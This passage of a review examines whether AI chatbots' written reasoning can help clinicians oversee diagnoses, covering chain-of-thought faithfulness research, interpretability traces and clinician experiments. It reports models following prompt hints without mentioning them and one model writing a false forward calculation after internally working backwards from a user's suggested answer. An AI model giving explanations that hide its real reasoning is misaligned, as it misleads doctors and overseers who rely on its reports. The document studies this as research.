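The groups of "similar" cases mostly followed organ systems, so they could include two patients with quite different lung diseases, about whom a good doctor would reason differently. Patel was the only person to check the graphs and did not collect doctors' reasoning about the same cases for comparison. The study gives hospitals no evidence that they can generalise from a few checked explanations, but it does not show that models reason erratically about truly similar patients.

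It gives stronger evidence against judging reasoning by its form. Instructions to reflect in a structured way led the models to write about a third more steps comparing diagnoses, but didn't make their reasoning more consistent across similar cases. Two models' graphs were about as similar when both got a case right (0.488) as when both got it wrong (0.484).

### The case against written reasoning and the best reply

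In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues set out the conditions any model's written reasoning must meet to count as a faithful explanation. The steps must be relevant, so that changing one can change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on those steps and not on some other cause. The text must include every important cause, though not every small calculation. The reasoning should also be sound, but they apply this condition less strictly because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

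They then collect cases in which models fail these requirements. Hint tests reveal causes that the stated reasoning leaves out. In other cases, a model makes an error in its written steps and still gets the right result. For example, it may calculate one side of a triangle as 16 and later use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The written steps, followed literally, would not lead to the model's answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

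The likely reason, in their view, is that a neural network follows many routes to an answer at once, whereas a text can only give one step after another. Models can also have spare routes that take over when a researcher blocks the main one. This supports the claim that written reasoning is incomplete, but it also weakens the evidence from ablation, because the answer can stay the same after a reason is removed even if the model had originally used that reason.

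Zaman and Srivastava (2025) offer the best reply to hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that these tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

Researchers tested three small language models on general-knowledge and science questions. At least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the usual standard, meaning that the model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They then replaced the written reasoning in these cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the written reasoning had influenced some of the answers. A further analysis found that a hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the text never mentioned it. The hint may, for instance, lead a model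 to write down only the facts that favour the hinted option.

The models also wrote many explanations for the same question. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for almost 90% of questions, while the other two did so for fewer than 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, extra attempts made little difference for any of the models.

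A patient or doctor usually reads only one explanation. If each one has a probability p of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of k explanations does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts (k = 16) mentions it is 81%, but nine out of ten readers shown a single explanation would see one that leaves the hint out. Extra attempts can therefore show that a model is able to mention an influence, but they don't make any single explanation more complete.

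The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues want to keep using it as long as developers test it. They disagree about whether leaving out a decisive influence makes an explanation unfaithful or only incomplete. The difference may hardly matter to a doctor checking a diagnosis. If a model wrongly answers "gallstones" because the prompt contained that answer, an explanation that correctly describes how it weighed the symptoms still hides the mistake.

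The reply is stronger for difficult problems, where a model may need to write out intermediate steps to find the answer. Those steps are then part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this and, like Jacovi and Goldberg, suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can alter an intermediate step in its calculation without changing the question. Lindsey and colleagues, who found the hidden step through Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how the model chose what to ask about a patient. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept, and estimated how strongly each one affected the others and the next word.

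The patient was a 32-year-old woman in the 30th week of pregnancy. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom it would ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. This was a sensible choice because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure and can affect eyesight.

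The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for the disease were active inside the model. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the disease, including visual problems. Features for other diagnoses, mainly disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active, but more weakly.

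The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. This weakened the features for related symptoms and changed the model's most likely question to one about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The change is good evidence that the internal signal for preeclampsia helped produce the original question. The model's written rationale also named preeclampsia, so it was accurate in this respect.

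The same method can show that written reasoning is false, not just incomplete. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate five times the cosine of 23,423 after a user said the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by five. Internally, it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get the cosine.

The medical trace covers a single textbook case, though, and Lindsey and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. The diagram shows only part of the model's activity. In another of their examples, a man has fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing heart failure with a blocked coronary artery or had simply picked a symptom that often occurs with heart disease.

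Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for internal disease signals on a larger scale. They gave 11 open models thousands of hospital discharge notes, which medical coders had already sorted by main diagnosis into 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulation. For each category they calculated a direction in the model's internal activity:

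direction = average activity for notes in the category − average activity for all other notes

They first broke the activity down into features, which are easier to interpret. Given one note from a category and one from elsewhere, the best single feature for that category responded more strongly to the note from the category 80% to 92% of the time in Qwen models and 70% to 90% of the time in Gemma models. The features were not just reacting to disease names, since only two or three of the ten best for a category responded to a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction".

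The researchers could influence which category a model chose by adding a category's direction to the model's activity. In a more realistic setting, this kind of steering gave the Qwen models 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. In a blinded comparison, clinicians tended to prefer answers that came with stronger disease signals, choosing them in 76% of the pairs where the signals differed most.

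These signals are much coarser than the one in the preeclampsia trace. "Diseases of the circulation" covers both a heart attack and varicose veins, so a doctor could learn little from an active signal about why a model suggested one and not the other. The clinicians' preference shows that they found the answers more convincing, but it doesn't show whether the stated reasons led to the diagnoses. To test that, the researchers would have to suppress the signal for a disease that an explanation cites and see whether the diagnosis changes.

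Finding the right information inside a model also does not guarantee that anyone can use it to prevent a mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) concludes that internal methods could not correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were almost perfect. The small gains from steering are a little more encouraging. For now, few clinics could use such methods during a consultation. Barez and colleagues note that the methods need a lot of computing power, do not yet scale to the most capable models, and usually produce their analysis only after the model has answered.

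## How an explanation could improve oversight

Showing a chatbot's reasoning improves oversight only if the explanation differs in some way when the advice is wrong, and the reader notices the difference and acts on it. Across all patients, the display must also stop more errors than it makes convincing.

### Four premises and their objections

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. Its explanation contains a visible flaw, such as citing a symptom the patient denied, for 8 of those 80 and for 8 of the other 20. When a doctor finds a flaw, the chance that the diagnosis is right falls from 80% to 50%, and when the doctor finds none, it rises to 86%. If flaws were equally common among right and wrong diagnoses, the chance would stay at 80% either way.

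Real explanations may be closer to that second situation. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) describe two ways this happens. An AI can give bad advice for a credible reason, so the reader sees nothing wrong. It can also give good advice for a bad reason, and a reader who notices may reject the advice. A reader who avoids that mistake still has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

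A reader's ability to spot an error depends on what they know. Omissions are the hardest to spot because the explanation doesn't show what is missing. For example, a chatbot's reasoning about the patient with upper abdominal pain could leave out the tight chest and still contain only true statements. A reader who noticed the omission would already be considering a heart problem, and so would have done part of the diagnosis without the chatbot's help.

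Acting on a suspicion takes time and means contradicting a system that is usually right. Fok and Weld suggest that people whose intuition conflicts with an explanation often find it easier to explain the conflict away. Doctors also need a way to act, such as a record they can edit or a test they can order, and a patient at home at night may have neither.

The last premise is the most contested, because a fluent explanation makes wrong advice easier to accept, not just right advice. Fok and Weld cite studies in which merely showing an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality. An explanation can also persuade a doctor to follow good advice they would otherwise have ignored, so whether explanations help overall depends on which effect is larger.

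### Checkable is not the same as faithful

An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't reflect how the chatbot reached its diagnosis, can still expose an error. Suppose a chatbot diagnoses reflux because of an instruction in its prompt, but its explanation cites a normal heart tracing from last month. The doctor can look for the tracing in the patient's file and will catch an important mistake if there isn't one.

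A faithful explanation can be useless for oversight. If IADDx showed exactly how much each entity contributed to a disease's score, no doctor could tell whether 0.60 was the right value for burning behind the breastbone.

Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. This seems right, but checking the stated facts would not have exposed the hidden influence in the hint tests. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do and help developers find its faults. This exception is large because a hospital would use the same chatbot for thousands of patients.

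### What it costs to check

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that over-reliance often results from this choice. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

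They tested this with 731 people and a simulated AI that named one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, but made no difference in small and medium-sized ones. Routes written out as "left, up, right" took more effort to check and helped less. Over-reliance also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

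The experiment's design guaranteed that whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the error. Medicine can't offer that guarantee. The experiment shows that people will check when checking is easy and conclusive, but it doesn't show how often a medical explanation contains such a clear sign of error.

Fok and Weld found a similar pattern when they compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the team either failed to do so or did just as well without explanations. However, Fok and Weld made these judgements after the results were public, and only one of the 29 tasks, the treatment of sepsis, was clearly medical.

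One of Fok and Weld's thought experiments fits diagnosis better than the ordinary maze does. In it, the task is to say which of three exits has the shortest route. A route to one exit proves that the exit can be reached, but not that it is the closest. Fok and Weld expect that showing only this route would not help, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would. A diagnosis is also a claim that one disease fits better than the others, so a path from burning to reflux does little to verify it unless the doctor can see how well heart disease fits the same findings.

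Recorded findings are the easiest part of a chatbot's explanation to check, often taking only seconds. A false finding is a clear warning, but this check verifies only the input, and a chatbot can still draw the wrong conclusion from a perfect record.

Each link in the graph needs to be checked against both medical knowledge and the patient's case. For the medical knowledge check, an experienced doctor knows at once that reflux causes burning, but might need several minutes with a reference work for a rare disease. Patients can only check whether a link fits their own case.

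A long written argument takes the most work to check. The reader has to check each claim, whether the conclusion follows, and whether anything is missing. For a short consultation, that can take as long as reading the transcript and thinking the case through. Developers can reduce this work by putting the patient's own words next to each claim, or by having the chatbot name the test that would distinguish between the two leading diseases. A doctor can order that test without judging the rest of the argument.

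Even quick checks take a lot of time when there are many patients. Suppose a chatbot is wrong about 5% of patients, its reasoning takes two minutes to read, and reading it exposes half of the errors. A clinician would then spend an average of 80 minutes reading 40 explanations to catch one error. If the chatbot were wrong about only 1% of patients, catching one error would take 200 explanations and nearly seven hours. That may still be worthwhile if the error is missing a heart attack, but not if it is recommending the wrong brand of antacid.

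### Measuring reliance in both directions

To find out whether an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, and calculate two shares:

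relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their own right answer / all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who always recognises which answer is better scores 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. Relative self-reliance measures oversight in the sense of resisting bad advice.

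An explanation can raise a doctor's relative AI reliance and lower their relative self-reliance. In an invented example, a doctor sees 1,000 patients and correctly diagnoses 70% of them unaided, whether or not the AI is right. When both are wrong, the final diagnosis stays wrong. Adding an explanation raises the doctor's relative AI reliance from 50% to 60% and lowers their relative self-reliance from 80% to 60%.

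If the AI is wrong about 20% of patients, there are 240 patients for whom only the AI is right and 140 for whom only the doctor is. The explanation leads the doctor to accept good advice for 24 more patients (10% of 240) and bad advice for 28 more (20% of 140), a net loss of four. The result changes with the AI's error rate:

| AI wrong about | Right diagnoses, AI alone | Doctor with AI, no explanation | Doctor with AI and explanation | Effect of the explanation |
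|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of patients | 900 | 821 | 834 | +13 |
| 20% of patients | 800 | 792 | 788 | −4 |
| 30% of patients | 700 | 763 | 742 | −21 |

In general, the change per patient is

(1 − e)(1 − h) × change in relative AI reliance + e × h × change in relative self-reliance

where e is the AI's error rate and h is the share of patients the doctor gets right unaided. Here the explanation does harm once the AI is wrong about more than roughly 18% of patients.

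In the top row, the explanation improves accuracy, but the doctor would have done even better by accepting every answer the AI gave. The gain comes from persuading the doctor to agree with the AI, and oversight gets worse. In the bottom row, the doctor and the AI are equally accurate and do better together than either does alone, but the explanation removes a third of that benefit. If a study reported only final accuracy, the top row would look like a success for oversight.

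*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reports a 2024 experiment that showed this trade-off. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than those that only marked important features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

The two shares are limited because they give a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed case of reflux. They also classify decisions by their outcomes. Fok and Weld object to this because if an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, accepting the AI's advice is sensible even when the AI turns out to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

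### The case for testing instead of explaining

If explanations are slow to check and persuade as well as inform, a hospital might do better to test whether the chatbot works without examining its reasoning. Medicine has often relied on treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium steadies mood.

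Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Doctors also can't fully explain their own judgement, which draws on years of experience they can't put into words. On this view, developers should test a system on real patients against usual care, restrict it to the tasks it has passed, and keep monitoring the results. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will miss more diagnoses, even if its staff feel they understand the system better.

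*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) cautions against requiring medical AI to be explainable. It accepts that explanations can be useful for studying a system as a whole, but objects to using them for single patients, where a reader often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen) also opposes making explainability a legal requirement.

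Utah is testing a similar approach. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. An earlier Utah pilot, with Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%.

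These numbers limit what the reviews can reveal. If physicians find no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If they find none among 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. If reviewers check 10% of renewals, about seven bad ones would go through before there was an even chance that a reviewer had seen one. This is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most harm is mild and visible to the patient. Such reviews would be a poor way to detect that a chatbot misses heart attacks, especially if patients who were wrongly reassured later went to a different hospital.

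The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a pilot agreement is not an endorsement and that it aims to gather 12 months of data before making policy. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot, according to the state's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that developers don't have to choose between testing and explaining, because they should test thoroughly anyway. They add that trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can quickly become outdated. Explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. They also think the objection about single patients applies mainly to images, where highlighting a region doesn't show what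 in that region influenced the system's output. If an explanation instead singles out a patient's blood sugar, a doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it is a sensible reason.

Utah's pilot supports part of this reply. A physician who approves each of the first 100 prescriptions is overseeing individual cases, and needs to see what the AI recorded to do that well. So the testing itself depends on people who can check individual decisions.

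But the reply shows only that explanations could be useful. The weaknesses of trials are a reason to trust explanations only if explanations catch what trials miss, and Cinà and colleagues report no measurements of whether they do. The fairest response to both sides is to treat the display as part of the treatment and test it too, by comparing clinicians who use the same chatbot with and without the display.

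### What the law asks

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly, so a chatbot for patients can't qualify, however well it explains its diagnoses.

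The condition is closer to Fok and Weld's idea of verification than to faithfulness, because it concerns whether a professional can review the basis for the advice. It does not require evidence that professionals review it, or that they catch errors when they do.

The European Union's AI Act focuses more on the person overseeing the system. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many AI systems that count as medical devices, so that people can monitor them effectively and intervene. Under the Act, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

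A separate article gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. This right covers emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. The explanation must describe the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could provide this without knowing how the model reached its output.

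As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date of the high-risk rules for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals and developers should confirm which timetable is in force before relying on either.

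## What experiments with clinicians found

Few researchers have compared clinicians who use the same chatbot with and without its explanations. In most experiments, something else changed along with the explanation, such as the quality of the advice or who interviewed the patient, so a rise in accuracy can't be attributed to the explanation alone.

### Accuracy with and without an explanation

The earlier experiments used AI that reads medical images, and the explanations helped little. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 US clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read about patients whose breathing had suddenly failed, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) were as causes. They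 saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

The clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations therefore reduced the loss by about two points, but this could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points.

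Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that outlines a region of an image and names the feature it detected there, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. The names are terms that dermatologists use to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole. The researchers checked whether the system's explanations were faithful by scrambling the regions it had marked as important.

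In one experiment, 116 clinicians judged skin images in three phases: alone, with the AI's diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation, but the second increase was well within chance. Their trust in the AI's decisions, however, rose by 17.5%, and their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3%. In the last phase the system also reported how certain it was, but clinicians trusted its predictions equally whether the reported certainty was high (6.95 on average) or low (6.96).

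The best result for explanations so far comes from radiologists. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 radiologists in the US with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, which gave 2,020 assessments. They typed in each diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4.

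| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| A differential of five diseases | 30 | 65% for the first disease, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| A step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

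The radiologists with step-by-step explanations also did 7.2 points better than those with a bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points better than those with a differential (3.2 to 16.3). The first comparison is the most relevant here because both groups received a single diagnosis, but only one received the reasoning behind it.

But they did not receive the same diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists followed its correct diagnoses about nine times out of ten, so one extra correct case could add up to 4.5 percentage points (0.9 / 20) to a group's accuracy, which would be more than half of the difference.

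Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better. They then kept only the cases in which GPT-4 had been right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step explanations and 95.8% with a differential. The step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant effect. However, the percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and scores this high suggest that GPT-4 was probably right about nearly all of them, so there were few errors for an explanation to help anyone catch. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that this comparison drops the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The adjusted result is encouraging,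 but the experiment would have been more convincing if every group had received the same diagnoses.

The radiologists rated all three kinds of output about equally helpful, so a hospital would have learned little from their ratings about which kind made them more accurate.

### When the advice is wrong

Spitzer and colleagues wanted to know whether the radiologists had become better at rejecting bad advice or only more willing to accept good advice, so they counted how often the radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis as their own. They counted separately for outputs with correct explanations and outputs with incorrect ones, which is why some of the results are ranges.

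When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time after a step-by-step explanation and 25% to 31% of the time after a bare diagnosis, so the explanation did not visibly help them reject errors. When GPT-4 was right, they followed it 91% to 94% of the time with the explanation and 81% to 90% without. The benefit over a bare diagnosis seems to have come from receiving more correct advice and following it more often. The researchers write that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors", but their figures support this only in comparison with the differential. The 30% figure also comes from only four wrong diagnoses, each seen by 23 radiologists.

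Radiologists who saw a differential followed a wrong first entry 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors draw up differentials to avoid settling on one disease too early. GPT-4's first entry was wrong in seven cases; the correct diagnosis was second in three of these and missing from the list in the other four. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diseases looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. That may explain the errors in the four cases where the correct diagnosis was missing, but not in the three where it was listed second.

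The length of the text may also have contributed. The differentials averaged about 209 words, or roughly 40 per disease, while a step-by-step explanation had about 189 words on a single disease. Forty words may be too few to compare two diseases well. The errors also differed between the formats. When a differential lists the right disease just below a wrong first entry, the first entry is probably a near miss, which is harder to recognise than a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient at all.

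An explanation can also cite sources. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical texts, answers questions and shows the passages it relied on. In their experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

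The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of them, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right. Schemmer and colleagues call such rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

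These averages hide a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not:

| Physician's view of the citations | Only CORA was right | Physician switched to CORA's answer | Only the physician was right | Physician kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 121 | 93 (77%) | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 50 | 17 (34%) | 25 | 23 (92%) |

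Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have a supporting citation, and in 2 of 25 when it did not. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

Still, it was usually sensible to take the citations seriously. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. The table also shows that physicians made a less obvious mistake in the other direction. When the citations seemed not to support CORA and only one side was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. The physicians kept their own answer in most of these cases, so they avoided 23 errors but missed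 33 corrections. The counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of all decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer than they did using their own judgement, although they would then have caught none of CORA's mistakes.

The figures do not prove that a supporting citation made physicians defer to CORA, because the researchers did not vary the citations. They also asked for the ratings after each physician had seen CORA's answer, and a physician who already found that answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. The fall from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions. The 35% comes from 23 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

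The study also cannot isolate the benefit of the citations, because every physician saw them. Some might have corrected their answers after seeing only CORA's choice, or after thinking again. Participants also had to rate each passage before they could continue, which a busy doctor in a clinic does not have to do. These limits are a concern because an earlier study cited by Chanda and colleagues found that people without medical training trusted AI answers more when the answers carried citations, even randomly chosen ones.

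In the melanoma experiment, clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. The increase could be due to chance (the confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to 10.9 points), but the results provide no evidence that the explanations helped clinicians reject the AI's wrong diagnoses.

### Trees, flowcharts and graphs

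None of the experiments in this section tested a path from a knowledge graph on its own. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It compared four ways of laying out an AI's reasons: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. A tree or flowchart resembles a diagnosis path because the reader follows lines from one item to the next.

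Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients whose lung disease could be early cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation. They had up to 90 seconds to study each patient's records. Then they saw the AI's diagnosis, opened the explanation and chose one of three answers. The AI made mistakes more often in half of the blocks than in the other half.

| Format | Accuracy | Time per patient | Workload (lower is easier) | Trust (1 to 5) |
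|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 7.92 | 4.17 |

The format had no detectable effect on accuracy, but doctors made so few errors that an effect would have been hard to detect. Each format was used for 220 diagnoses, and the best and worst differed by about four errors (six against ten). The experiment could have missed a format that halved the number of errors on difficult cases. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can show which layout is quicker to read, but not whether doctors need an explanation at all.

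The times are more informative. With the more reliable AI, the decision tree was the fastest format at 79 seconds. With the less reliable one it took 107 seconds, nearly as long as the flowchart. The table's time rose only from 85 to 91 seconds. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors check more carefully when the AI seems unreliable. If so, a tree may be quick to read when the doctor agrees with it but slow to verify, because checking a doubtful branch means rereading the branches above it. In a table, the reader can check one item without the rest. The experiment did not record what the doctors looked at, so this explanation is a guess.

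Trust also depended on familiarity. The doctors trusted highlighted text the most, although Chu and colleagues had expected them to trust it the least. Eight of the 22 doctors preferred it, many of them because it looks like what chatbots already produce and keeps the patient's full record in view. Five preferred the decision tree and two the flowchart. Choosing the most popular format would therefore mean choosing one that the doctors found more work than the tree or the table.

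DiagLink shows physicians a graph with paths from candidate diseases to the patient's symptoms. Zhou and colleagues tested it with 12 physicians and 12 volunteers who played patients, using scenarios from a British exam for physicians. Each patient saw a different physician with each of three systems, including DiagLink. In the comparison system, physicians questioned the patient themselves by text chat and could consult the same language model and graph in separate windows.

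With DiagLink, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 9 of the 12 cases, versus 7 with the comparison system. Their top three included the correct diagnosis in 11 cases, versus 9. The average time fell from 18.6 to 7.8 minutes, and the physicians' rating of their workload fell by almost half.

A difference of two cases is weak evidence, especially since different physicians handled the same patient. The time saving is much too large to be chance, but the graph probably contributed little to it. DiagLink had interviewed the patient and written up the history before the physician began, while physicians using the comparison system had to do both themselves within 20 minutes. DiagLink also displayed estimated likelihoods, written reasoning and suggested treatments, any of which could have helped. To measure what the paths contributed, the researchers would have had to give some physicians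 DiagLink without them.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the physicians how much they trusted each of the three diseases DiagLink listed for each patient. On a scale from 0 to 100, their trust averaged 81 for correct diagnoses and 30 for incorrect ones. This difference does not necessarily show good judgement, because the physicians could see DiagLink's own likelihood scores, which were also much higher for correct diagnoses (67 against 36). Many of the incorrect diagnoses were also lower-ranked alternatives to a correct one, and giving these a low rating is easier than recognising that the top-ranked disease is wrong.

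### Testing for anchoring with twelve cases

To test for anchoring, Zhou and colleagues built a third version, identical to DiagLink except that it withheld its diagnoses until the physician asked for them. The first diagnosis was correct in 10 of 12 cases with this version and in 9 of 12 with the normal one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.00), and they concluded that DiagLink had no noticeable anchoring effect.

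Twelve cases are far too few for that conclusion. The test they used, McNemar's test, looks only at the cases that came out right with one version and wrong with the other. If there are n such cases and all of them favour the same version, the p-value is

p = 2 × 0.5ⁿ

By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Five such cases give p = 0.0625, which is too high, and six give 0.031. Physicians were right in 10 cases when the diagnoses came late, so they would have had to be right in no more than 4 when the diagnoses came early. This test could therefore have detected anchoring only if it had led physicians to a wrong diagnosis in at least half of all the consultations.

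If seeing the diagnoses early turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 20% of cases and never did the reverse, this would be a serious fault in a hospital, but a test with 12 cases would detect it only about 2% of the time. By the same calculation, the p-value for DiagLink's improvement from 7 correct first diagnoses to 9 could not have been lower than 0.5.

The number of correct diagnoses is also a poor measure of anchoring. When the system is right, a physician who copies it and one who reasons independently can give the same answer. The difference shows only when the system is wrong, which happened too rarely in this study to measure it. The only case in which a physician using DiagLink listed no acceptable diagnosis was that of the patient whose lungs were scarred by an antibiotic. After thinking it over, the physician gave the same three wrong diagnoses as DiagLink.

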